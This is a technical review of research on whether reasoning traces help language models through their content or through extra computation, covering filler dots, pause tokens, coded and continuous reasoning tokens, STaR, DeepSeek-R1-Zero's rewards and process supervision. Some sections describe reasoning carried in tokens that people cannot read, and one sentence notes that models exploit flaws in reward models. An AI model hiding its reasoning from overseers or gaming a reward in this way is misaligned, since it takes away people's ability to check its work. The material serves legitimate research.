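Writing "74" as a token gets around this limit, because the token enters at the first layer and can be processed by all 60. The token carries the result only because the model chose it over "75" and every other token. A dot that would come next regardless of what the model had computed carries no result back to the first layer. This is true whoever writes the dots, as long as neither their kind nor their number depends on the problem.

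Complexity theory makes the limit precise. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, where the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length n (such as n² or n³). The gates can take votes, for example by checking whether most of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that a transformer that answers immediately can only solve problems in TC⁰. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, point out that the proof also covers filler. Adding n² dots makes the input longer, but a polynomial of a polynomial is still a polynomial, and the depth hasn't changed. A long enough chain of thought does take a transformer beyond TC⁰, to problems such as finding whether a path connects two points in a network or working out the combined effect of a long series of reshufflings. (That these problems lie outside TC⁰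 rests on standard assumptions in complexity theory.)

Filler probably still helps with some problems inside TC⁰. To decide whether any combination of k items out of n has some property, a model could use nᵏ dots, checking one combination at each dot. *Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) cites 2025 papers by Merrill and Sabharwal and by London and Kanade as further work on how such tokens extend what transformers can compute.

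These theorems describe what happens to a fixed model as problems grow without limit. They don't show that a particular 60-layer model lacks the depth to solve a particular word problem, or that a model will learn the solutions that filler tokens make possible.

### A task built for dots

Pfau and colleagues designed a task that suits filler. In 3SUM, the model is given a list of short digit strings and must determine whether there are any three whose digits add up to a multiple of ten in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three qualify, since 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. Filler dots allow a simple parallel method. Each dot position adds one pair of strings, the next layer searches for a third string that completes the sum, and the answer position checks whether any dot position has a match.

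"Let's Think Dot by Dot" tests a four-layer model with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch. On lists of six strings, the model learned the task with or without dots. On lists of twelve, it reached 100% accuracy with dots and only 66% without, which was close to guessing, even though the model without dots trained for five times as long.

To check that the model was using the dots, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on lists of 14 strings and retrained only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original number. This is roughly what the method above would predict, because the model originally had about twice as many dots as pairs to add.

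The model needed meaningful tokens during training, though not when it answered. Half of the training examples contained a written trace listing the sums of all the pairs, and the other half had dots in its place. When Pfau and colleagues trained a model only on examples with dots, accuracy stayed at about 71% from all three random starting points, no better than without dots. Predicting the next dot is trivial, so the only useful feedback came from the final "True" or "False", and that was too little for the model to discover the method.

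The type of written trace also mattered. Pfau and colleagues tried traces in which later steps depended on the results of earlier ones, as in most human reasoning, but these did not teach the model to use dots in eight of nine runs. The ninth model scored above 95%, but it still scored 93.0% with a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them. Pfau and colleagues concluded that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, since ordinary text contains few demonstrations of parallel methods.

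### Pauses and placeholders

Other researchers trained models on a special token, the *pause token*, which Goyal and colleagues (2024) introduced. According to the summary in *Reading Between the Dots*, models improved on a range of benchmarks when trained with pause tokens from pretraining onwards, but results were mixed when the tokens were added only during fine-tuning. Ramji and colleagues added pause tokens late in training to three models, and all three did worse than before on every benchmark they report. This comparison put pause tokens at a disadvantage, because the unmodified models could write out their reasoning, while the modified models produced pause tokens instead.

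In *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023) compared placeholder tokens with meaningful notes. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to insert notes while reading. For example, after "Alice is at the park. Bob is with Alice.", the model could write a question about where Bob is, then answer that he is at the park. The training questions required combining at most two facts. On test questions that required four, accuracy was 37.4% without notes and 97.8% with them.

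For the control, they trained the model with a single underscore in each place where a note would go. This worked better than putting underscores after every sentence or at the end, but it helped far less than real notes did. They concluded that the content of the notes matters more than the extra computation.

The control for these stories is too weak to support that conclusion, because one underscore replaces a note of about ten words. The paper's chess experiments are better matched. The model reads a game as a list of squares, such as "c2 c4", and has to name the piece on a given square. Each note is one letter, as in "c2 P c4" for a pawn, and the control replaces it with one underscore. In games longer than any in training, notes raised accuracy from 82.9% to 94.8%, while underscores helped only slightly. Notes and underscores added the same number of positions, so nearly all of the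 benefit came from having the right letter there.

Some of that benefit may have come from training. A model that learns to write "P" receives a correct label for every move, unlike a model that reads underscores. Lanchantin and colleagues tested whether more data could make up for the missing labels on the stories, but the model without notes remained far behind even with sixteen times as many examples.

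### Large models that use filler untrained

Tests of commercial models in 2023 found very little benefit from filler tokens. Lanham and colleagues saw no benefit from filler dots in Anthropic's Claude, and Sachan (2023), in *LLMs Are (Mostly) Not Helped by Filler Tokens*, found none in GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Results for GPT-4 were mixed, with slight improvements on some tasks.

By late 2025 the findings had changed. *Recent LLMs Can Use Filler Tokens or Problem Repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) tested models on 907 fairly easy competition problems and a set of generated arithmetic expressions with five to seven operations. Each prompt contained ten solved examples in the same format and ended with "Answer:", so that the model had to give a number immediately. In one condition, the prompt included a count from 1 to 100 or 300 as filler. In another, it repeated the problem several times in a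 row. The table gives accuracy for some of the models.

| Model | Maths, no filler | Maths, count to 300 | Maths, problem five times | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, count to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 58.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0 | 44.0 | 42.3 | 44.0 | 52.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.1 | 46.9 | 43.2 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
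| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 32.7 | 35.8 | 16.2 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 30.4 | 29.8 | 16.7 | 18.0 |
| GPT-4o | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 | 15.0 | 14.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.9 | 10.6 | 11.4 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

Filler tokens clearly improve accuracy for the models that were already best at answering directly, but help the rest little or not at all. The kind of filler makes little difference. On the maths problems, Opus 4.5 scored 50% after repeated dots and 51% after 300 words of lorem ipsum, a standard placeholder text.

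A reader of the post suggested that the prompt might be responsible, since it included a statement that the filler gave the model extra space to process the problem. Greenblatt therefore ran Opus 4.5 with that statement but no filler, and accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as the baseline. Accuracy was 50.4% with unexplained filler and 51.1% with filler labeled as a distraction, so the improvement came from the extra token positions.

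Repeating the problem helped the strongest models about as much as counting did, and helped Qwen3 noticeably more. A second copy contains no new information, but it may be more useful than numbers because each token in a transformer can attend only to earlier tokens. The model processes the opening words of the first copy without access to the question that follows, but it can use that question when it processes the same words in the second copy.

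The problems contain a lot of arithmetic, and filler and repeats may help only with the arithmetic. Greenblatt's results don't settle this, but Greenblatt guesses that repeats also help with other parts of maths problems.

### What happens at the dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks looked for the same effect in models whose internal states they could inspect. They used four tasks, each with a known intermediate result, and told the models to answer without any reasoning:

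- adding a number to one fact, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93
- adding two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon
- giving a letter of a name that the model has to find first, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana
- solving a chain of equations, such as ab = 51, da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?

The last problem takes the model from 51 to 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. The actual problems also contained variables that didn't affect the answer.

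| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter of a name | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter of a name | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Equations (easier version) | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

Accuracy rose as the filler got longer, levelled off, and then fell when the filler was very long. For one-fact addition, accuracy was highest with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters. Filler also helped Kimi K2.5, a later model trained in long reasoning, when the researchers suppressed that reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39% to 48% on two-fact problems and from 31% to 46% on equations. The model could also produce the filler itself. It did so in 71% of attempts, and in those attempts 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy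 on equations from 28.7% to 45.8%.

The size of the gain depends on the task. DeepSeek V3 gained 30 points on equations here, but only about two points on Greenblatt's maths problems. The chain of equations may have benefited most because the model needed more room to find the right variables among several and hold their values. Filler adds no steps in sequence, but the model probably had enough depth already, since it has about 60 layers and the chain has only four operations.

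The researchers then read the model's internal states with a *logit lens*, which shows the token a hidden state would produce if decoded at that point. When the model answered two-fact problems correctly, the first atomic number appeared at the early dots, the second at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers usually appeared but the sum was missing.

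To test whether the model relies on these states, the researchers copied the stored states at the dots from one problem into another that asked for a different fact plus the same number. The answer to the first problem then rose from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, which showed that the model does use them. With 100 dots, the model gave that answer 13% of the time. For problems with two facts, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was readable produced 93% of the effect of transplanting all 53. The model therefore builds different states at the dots for different problems, even though the dots themselves are always the same.

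Brauer and colleagues also compared dots with written reasoning on the equations. When DeepSeek V3 wrote its steps out, each intermediate value appeared just before the model wrote it. With dots, the values appeared in the same order from lower to higher layers as in a direct answer, but spread over more positions. The theory leads us to expect this pattern from width without extra depth, though they caution that this is a visual comparison on a single task.

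Filler does more than add computation, however, because the choice of tokens also affects accuracy. On one-fact addition, scrambling the numbers or letters lowered accuracy by about ten points, removing more than half of the gain from filler, even though the ordered and scrambled versions take up the same positions and neither contains information about the problem. *Not All LLM Reasoning Is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports more extreme differences for Qwen3-235B on four-digit multiplication. In one setting, where the model scored 90.6% without filler, Fibonacci numbers added 1.5 points, while lists of animals, fruits or colours brought accuracy close to zero. The paper attributes some of these effects to filler pushing the model into a different mode of behaviour. A bad result with one kind of filler is therefore weak evidence that extra positions are useless. On Greenblatt's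 arithmetic problems, for example, counting to 100 cut Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%, but ten copies of the problem raised it to 68.3%.

### How much of a real trace's gain does filler provide?

Pfau et al. and Greenblatt each report accuracy on the same problems with no added tokens, with filler and with real reasoning. In 2SUM, the second task in Pfau et al., the model counts pairs of strings that add up to zero. A code revealed only at the end shifts all the digits. The filler repeats the coded strings with dots between them.

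| Task and model | Nothing | Filler | Real trace | Filler's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM, 12 strings, small trained model | 66% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2SUM, small trained model | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% | 91% |
| Competition maths, Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.0% | 90.6% | 13% |

The first two results show that tokens without meaning can improve accuracy when the task is parallel and training teaches the model to use the extra positions. The third is a much better guide to ordinary reasoning. Opus 4.5 had up to 12,000 tokens for its real traces and far fewer for filler, but more filler wouldn't have closed the accuracy gap. Accuracy was 51.5% when the model counted to 1,000 and 50.2% when it counted to 3,000.

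*Not All LLM Reasoning Is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* supports the same conclusion. Filler helped Qwen3-235B on some tasks but could not match standard chain of thought. On multi-step arithmetic, the model scored close to zero without a reasoning trace, and no type of filler made a difference.

Meaning does not account for all of the remaining 87% for Opus 4.5. Unlike filler, a real trace both contains information a person can read and carries results from the top of the network back to the bottom, and it could carry those results without being readable.

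### Tokens that carry information nobody can read

Ramji and colleagues added 64 new tokens to models' vocabularies and trained the models to reason by writing up to 128 of these tokens before responding. A trace might be "C AE F A BB D". The model chooses each token and then reads it, so the token, unlike a filler dot, can carry a result back to the first layer. Each token holds at most six bits, so a full trace holds at most 768 bits, about as much as 96 characters of plain text.

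The new tokens start out meaning nothing to the model either. In the first phase of training, the model is given a problem, a written solution, some of the new tokens and the answer. The new tokens can attend to both the problem and the solution, but the answer can attend only to the problem and the new tokens. Any information from the solution that helps predict the answer therefore has to pass through the new tokens. Next, the model learns to generate these tokens from the problem alone, and finally reinforcement learning rewards traces that lead to good responses.

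The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the competition problems of MATH-500. The token counts include the response.

| Version | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified, writes its reasoning | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Code, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Code, all phases | 90.8% | 144 |
| Trained to write ordinary traces, then reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

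The code model scores 12.2 points higher than the pause model at the same length. It also had much more training, including on written solutions, so the content of its tokens can't explain the whole difference.

Shuffling the tokens is a more direct test. Rearranging a row of identical dots changes nothing, but rearranging the code tokens lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 82.8%. Cutting the code off after 32 tokens lowered it to 84.6%. The order of the tokens evidently affects the model's accuracy, even though a person learns nothing from it. Swapping code traces between problems would be a stricter test of whether each trace holds information about its own problem.

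The result is less clear on harder problems. On the 2025 AIME, a contest for strong high-school students, the code model scored 24.4% and the model with ordinary traces scored 25.6%. But the code model used 3,438 tokens on average, of which at most 128 could have been code. The rest was ordinary text in the response, which may well have contained most of the reasoning.

*Continuous chains of thought* use no tokens. Normally a model uses the output of its top layer to choose one token and loses everything else in that output. Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method in which the model takes the whole output, a long list of numbers, as its next input. Like a written token, this input lets the next step use everything computed so far.

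In *Training Continuous Chain of Thought Models*, Yerram, He and Choi (2026) compared several continuous methods on a Llama model with one billion parameters. On GSM8K, a model trained to write compact equations, about 27 tokens per problem, scored 61.9%. With six continuous steps, each a list of numbers instead of text, Coconut scored 45.3% and Sim-CoT, the best later method, scored 54.0%. Sim-CoT trains a second model to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding list. The lists therefore hold information about the problem that a machine can decode, even though a person can't read them.

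All these methods learn from written traces. Coconut replaces the written steps one at a time during training, and others train the model to imitate the internal states of a version that writes its steps out. As with the dots in 3SUM, the model learns from readable content that is absent when it answers. The continuous methods also did much worse once the written traces were long and realistic. Yerram and colleagues report that, with traces of about 350 tokens in ordinary prose, the best method they tested reached only about 40% of the accuracy of a model that wrote its reasoning out.

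## Did self-taught reasoning and outcome-based reinforcement learning test bad traces?

Many developers train models on traces that the models wrote themselves and check only the final answer, so nobody has to write or grade the steps. This approach has produced large gains, from STaR in 2022 to DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models in 2025. But the papers mostly compare a model trained on traces with one trained without them, or the same model before and after training, and when bad traces do appear, it is mostly by accident.

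### How STaR picks its traces

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR* (short for Self-Taught Reasoner), started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They also had a large set of questions with known answers and a few worked examples, typically ten. Each round of the method has five steps:

1. The current model reads the worked examples and writes a trace and an answer for every question.
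2. A program keeps the traces that end in the correct answer and discards the others.
3. The model tries the failed questions again, this time with the correct answer given as a hint. When the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out, the word "CORRECT" appears next to "grocery cart".
4. The program keeps a new trace if it ends in the correct answer, and deletes the hint, as if the model had managed without it.
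5. The researchers fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy levels off. Zelikman and colleagues call the hinted attempts *rationalization*. Without these attempts, the model learns nothing from questions it can't yet answer.

They describe the method as an approximation to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. For each question xᵢ the model samples a trace r̂ᵢ and an answer ŷᵢ, and the quantity to maximise is

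J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) ]

The indicator 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so J is the expected number of correct answers. Training changes the weights in the direction

∇J = Σᵢ E[ 1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ) · ∇ log p(ŷᵢ, r̂ᵢ | xᵢ) ]

The trace appears only in the second factor, which makes whatever the model wrote more likely. The first factor, which determines whether this happens, depends only on the answer. A flawless trace and a nonsensical one therefore receive equal weight if both end in the right answer.

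The content of traces can still affect training indirectly, because good traces may lead to right answers more often. How well the filter works depends on how often bad traces also reach the right answer. Suppose half of a model's traces are valid and 90% of those reach the right answer. If 1% of invalid traces also reach it, 99% of the kept traces are valid. That share falls to 82% if 20% of invalid traces reach the right answer, and to 75% if 30% do.

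Those last two rates are realistic for CommonsenseQA, where each question has five options. Zelikman and colleagues point out that guessing gets about 20% of the answers right whatever the quality of the reasoning, and that simple rules, such as picking the option closest in meaning to the question, get about 30% right. They say bad reasoning is even harder to filter out on yes-or-no questions, and they leave open how to do it.

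Their appendix collects bad traces that ended in correct answers. In one question, a squirrel runs up to its home, and the model has to decide what a small dog is likely to be barking up. The model wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree". Another trace gives no reason for its choice. The hints caused another problem when the researchers also included them in training. Asked where Billy waited for his wife to arrive from France, the model argued for the airport but answered "train station", the hinted option.

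So some of the traces that pass STaR's filter are invalid or irrelevant, though nobody counted them. The researchers asked 20 people to rank traces for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The raters were 30% more likely to rank the later trace above the earlier one. This is some evidence that training improved the traces, but the raters judged how well each trace justified the answer and did not check its steps. They also preferred STaR's traces to human-written ones, at least one of which was garbled.

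### Training with traces against training without them

The main comparison is with GPT-J fine-tuned to answer directly. The arithmetic task is to add two numbers of up to five digits, with a *scratchpad* that works through the digits from right to left.

| Accuracy (%) | Arithmetic | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, direct answer | not given | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Prompted, with trace | close to 0 beyond one digit | 36.6 | 3.1 |
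| Fine-tuned, direct answer | 76.3 | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | not given | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR, best result | 89.5 | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On GSM8K, reasoning traces did not help GPT-J until it had trained on them. It then scored nearly twice as high as the model trained only on answers, although both scores were very low.

The paper has no condition with filler, swapped or corrupted traces, so we can't tell how much of these gains came from token positions, format, relevant information or correct steps.

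The models also had different training data. On CommonsenseQA, the direct-answer model trained on every question and the best STaR model on 86.7% of them. On GSM8K, STaR used only 28.7%. Having less data should be a handicap, but STaR's data may also have been cleaner. Zelikman and colleagues mention that CommonsenseQA contains many typos and ambiguous questions, and the filter may have removed some of these because a model is less likely to reach their listed answers. Training a direct-answer model only on the questions that STaR kept would show how much this matters. On arithmetic, STaR may have had the advantage because it drew 10,000 problems per round from a pool of 50,000, while the direct-answer model trained on 10,000 in all.

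A surprising amount of the gain also came from the worked examples that the researchers usually put in front of each question during fine-tuning. When they left these examples out, STaR without hints fell from 68.8% to 60.9% on CommonsenseQA, less than one point above direct-answer training. With hints, it fell from 72.5% to 69.9%. They report only one score for the direct-answer model, so we can't tell whether examples would have helped it too.

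A better test of content would be to swap the traces that STaR kept between questions and fine-tune the same model on the result.

### What happened at higher temperatures

The paper's discussion comes closer to such a test than any of its tables. Zelikman and colleagues tried replacing the hints with more samples at a higher *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. They hoped the model would eventually find the right answers to hard questions. Instead, temperatures such as 0.5 and 0.7 consistently produced worse models than STaR without hints. The model reached far more correct answers through incorrect reasoning, and they write that "training on bad or irrelevant reasoning prevents generalization". On arithmetic, the scratchpads gradually became meaningless and the model stopped improving.

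Valmeekam and colleagues list STaR among the works that never explicitly tried to train on incorrect or irrelevant traces. This is accurate, but it omits an observation that bears directly on their question and suggests that bad traces do harm.

It is weak evidence, though. The paper reports no accuracies for the high-temperature models and no count of their bad traces. Changing the temperature and the number of samples changes the share of bad reasoning, but also how varied the traces are and which questions enter the training set. It is also unclear whether meaningless scratchpads stopped the model from improving or a model that was already deteriorating produced them.

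It is also odd that meaningless scratchpads survived the filter, because Zelikman and colleagues write elsewhere that a wrong scratchpad almost always led to a wrong sum. Repeated sampling may partly explain this. If a bad scratchpad has a 2% chance of ending in the right sum, ten attempts give an 18% chance that at least one will. The model may also have learned to add very short numbers without using the scratchpad, in which case the filter would accept anything written there. Each round of training on such scratchpads would then lead the model to write more of them.

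Later work shows that sampling many traces isn't harmful in itself. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists five successors to STaR that draw more than two samples per problem and use no hints. One of them, V-STaR, draws 16 and still improves from round to round. These successors also changed other things, such as the starting model, so their results don't refute the remark about bad reasoning.

Arithmetic would be a good domain for settling this question because a program can check every line of a scratchpad. Researchers could fix the sampling temperature, sort the traces with correct answers into valid and invalid, and train on equal numbers of each for the same problems.

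### Two successors that used wrong or empty traces differently

In *V-STaR*, Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024) objected that STaR throws away every solution with a wrong answer. They used these solutions to train a second model, the *verifier*, to rate solutions with right answers higher. For each new problem, the first model generates many solutions and the verifier picks one. On maths problems, this method was 6 to 17 points more accurate than earlier ones.

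V-STaR uses wrong solutions in training, but the model that writes the solutions trains only on those with right answers, as in STaR. It therefore doesn't test what happens when a model learns to write wrong solutions.

A side experiment did vary which successful solutions went into training. On MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks, Hosseini and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per task and kept at most eight that passed the tests, choosing those the verifier ranked highest. After three rounds they saw no substantial gain from this extra filter. This result does not show that the quality of the reasoning makes no difference once the answer is right, because the solution to these tasks is the program itself, and there is no separate trace that could be bad while the answer is good. The verifier had also learned only from whether solutions passed, not from labels on individual steps.

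Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024), in *Quiet-STaR*, extended the idea to ordinary web text. Their model, based on Mistral 7B, writes a short hidden thought after every token and uses it to predict what comes next. The reward for a thought is

log p(next tokens | this thought) − log (average of that probability over all thoughts sampled at this point)

This reward is more informative than STaR's because it measures how much each thought helps. All the thoughts sampled at one point have the same length, so a difference in reward can only come from the tokens they contain. But a thought doesn't have to be valid reasoning to score well. In one example, the thought is a close guess at the next words. After the text "The first of these tends to", the model generates the thought "in some sense - to be the more difficult", and the text continues with "trickiest for students".

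After the model was trained with thoughts on mathematical web pages, its accuracy rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, though it was not trained on either task. The researchers also trained the same model on the same text without thoughts, which rules out the text as the cause. Longer thoughts helped more, but they add token positions as well as content.

As a control without content, Quiet-STaR used the results Goyal and colleagues had reported for pause tokens. Their fine-tuning with pauses raised CommonsenseQA accuracy from 26.9% to 28.8% and lowered accuracy on GSM8K. Quiet-STaR infers that thoughts made of several tokens lead to more effective reasoning than pauses do. The comparison supports that inference, but the two studies started from models with different scores and used different numbers of extra tokens, and only Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned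 on the test tasks. Training Mistral with pauses as long as the thoughts, or giving it thoughts from another place in the text, would have been a much stronger control.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero, Kimi k1.5 and Tülu 3 were rewarded for

By 2025, developers were applying outcome supervision to much larger models and much longer traces. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero without showing it any example traces first. They used a fixed prompt that instructed the model to reason and then answer, with tags around each part.

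The reward had two components of equal weight. The *accuracy reward* checked the final answer, or ran test cases if the task was to write a program. The *format reward* checked that the reasoning was inside its tags, but neither component judged the reasoning itself. In 2022 Uesato and colleagues had compared feedback on answers with feedback on reasoning steps. The DeepSeek team avoided trained reward models for both answers and steps here, because models learn to exploit the flaws of such reward models in large-scale training.

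For each question the model writes 16 responses, and the training algorithm, GRPO, scores each one against the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose all 16 responses follow the format and four have the right answer. The format reward is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect the advantages. The four correct responses get an advantage of about +1.7 each, and the other twelve get about −0.6. A response that reached the right answer through two errors that cancelled still gets +1.7, while one with perfect reasoning and a slip in the last line gets −0.6. The algorithm therefore trains on some bad traces whenever the model writes any, and its reward doesn't separate them from good ones.

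During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The prompt asked for reasoning from the start, so this gain does not compare reasoning with direct answers. Training changed the weights as well as the length and content of the traces. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the preprint of the same work, words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. Late in training, accuracy and trace length both jumped when the team doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens. This result fits both the computational and the semantic explanation.

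One ablation in the preprint did change how traces were written. DeepSeek-R1-Zero often mixed English and Chinese in the same trace, so for the later DeepSeek-R1 the team added a reward for the share of words in the target language. They tested this reward on a smaller model with seven billion parameters. Its traces stayed in one language, its maths scores were about the same, and its coding scores fell slightly. A reader who knows both languages can learn as much from a mixed trace as from one in a single language, so the experiment tested readability and provides little evidence on whether the steps have to be correct or relevant.

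In *Kimi k1.5*, the Kimi Team (2025) also gave a model a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Before training, they removed multiple-choice questions and others whose answers a model could guess, because wrong reasoning could earn the reward. Yet they argued for keeping traces in which the model makes a mistake and then recovers, since these teach it to correct itself. Every such trace is invalid by the strict definition of validity. "Training on incorrect traces" can therefore mean training on wrong reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, or on mistakes that the model goes on to correct. The Kimi Team tried to exclude the first kind and encourage the second.

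*Tulu 3* (2024) describes supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences between responses, and finally "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which the model is rewarded when its output passes a check. Valmeekam and colleagues list both this work and DeepSeek-R1, and neither reward design contradicts what they write about the two. A reward for right answers would give the same training signal whether the steps helped because of their meaning or for some other reason.

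### Rewards that ignore the answer too

In 2025 Shao and colleagues rewarded responses at random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that in the best-known result, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open maths model, by 21.4 points on MATH-500. Rewards for correct answers raised it by 29.1 points. Random rewards therefore produced nearly three quarters of that gain without any feedback on whether the model was right.

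The effect was largely limited to certain models and tests. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found that random rewards, and even rewards for wrong answers, helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but not Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) notes that Tülu 3 is built on Llama 3.1, so this effect probably doesn't explain Tülu 3's gains.

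Researchers disagree about the cause, and each explanation gives the content of traces a different role.

GRPO clips updates to limit how far each one can change a token's probability, which affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. With a limit of 20%, an update can raise a token from 10% to at most 12%. A token at 90% would have to pass 100% to reach its upper limit, so clipping only ever restricts its decreases. Random rewards push tokens up and down equally, and clipping then leaves a drift towards whatever the model already tends to write. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code. On this account, training makes a useful way of reasoning more frequent without teaching new steps. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise holds that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's output is.

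Qwen2.5-Math-7B may have memorised many of the MATH-500 problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. If so, the trace may contribute very little on these problems. *Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes contamination because its training problems don't appear among Qwen's listed sources. This is only a partial reply, because the reconstruction test used the evaluation problems.

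*Reasoning or Memorization?* also found that the official chat template, the standard text placed around a question, sharply reduced the accuracy of the untrained Qwen models. That starting accuracy therefore probably understated what the models could do, and part of the "gain" from training may just come from learning the format.

*Checking the Checkers* also raises the possibility that stronger models benefit from random rewards regardless of model family, but it leaves the question open.

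The model in these experiments still wrote ordinary solutions to the problems, and only the rewards were arbitrary. The results therefore can't show that a model would do as well with irrelevant reasoning. Later researchers studied that question by damaging the traces themselves, in maze models and in fine-tuning data. The reward experiments do show that a rise in accuracy after reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily mean the rewards taught the model better steps. To support the claim that they did, a study needs at least a random-reward control and a test newer than the model.

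*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) removed the problems as well. An OLMo-2 model received strings of random tokens and coin-toss rewards for whatever it wrote in response. In one condition, each string followed an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and give a number, while in the other there was no instruction. The model's accuracy after 500 training steps differed sharply between the two conditions, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The traces in the first condition can't have contained correct steps towards an answer, because there was no problem to solve. The paper attributes the difference to the instruction drawing out behaviour the model already has, and to some of the random updates making this behaviour more usable. For these models, the form of a maths solution can affect the results of training even when the solution doesn't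 address an actual problem.

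## Did process supervision show that correct steps cause correct answers?

Unlike the outcome rewards behind STaR and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, process supervision gives feedback on each step of a solution. If this makes a model more accurate, that could be evidence that correct steps matter. But much of the evidence comes from choosing among finished solutions, which can improve accuracy without the model writing better solutions.

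### What reward models learn to predict

V-STaR's verifier is a *reward model*, which scores solutions written by another model, the *generator*. For an *outcome-supervised* reward model, a program compares each solution's final answer with the known one and gives every step the same label. For a *process-supervised* reward model, a person reads the solution and marks the first wrong step. The steps before it count as right, and that step and all later ones count as wrong.

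Here are two flawed solutions to the problem about Leah's chocolates, where the right answer is 32 + 42 − 35 = 39:

| Solution | Outcome labels | Process labels |
|---|---|---|
| 32 + 42 = 74. 74 − 35 = 41. Answer: 41. | wrong, wrong, wrong | right, wrong, wrong |
| 32 + 42 = 76. 76 − 35 = 39. Answer: 39. | right, right, right | wrong, wrong, wrong |

The reward model learns to estimate how likely a solution is to end in the right answer when trained on outcome labels, and how likely the steps so far are to be free of mistakes when trained on process labels.

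Researchers use the scores either to pick one of N solutions, as in V-STaR, or to train the generator to write more solutions like those that scored well. Picking one solution is called *best-of-N* selection, or reranking, and leaves the generator unchanged.

### Similar accuracy with fewer valid traces

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Their most process-based method was supervised fine-tuning on the dataset's human-written solutions. Their most outcome-based method reused STaR's filter for right answers, with five worked examples in the starting prompt and 96 attempts at each problem.

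At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem. The final answer came from a majority vote or from a vote weighted by a reward model's scores. For each main model, two human raters checked 200 solutions that reached the right answer. The *trace error* is the share of these solutions with at least one wrong step. The low end of each range in the table includes only solutions where both raters found an error, and the high end includes those where either did.

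| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers (%) | Trace error (%) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 | 7.9–31.7 |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 | 4.8–18.0 |
| Right answers only | Outcome-supervised | 16.6 | 12.4 | 2.1–22.8 |
| Human solutions | Outcome-supervised | 14.8 | 4.4 | 0.6–8.3 |
| Human solutions | Process-supervised | 14.1 | 3.5 | 0.5–6.5 |

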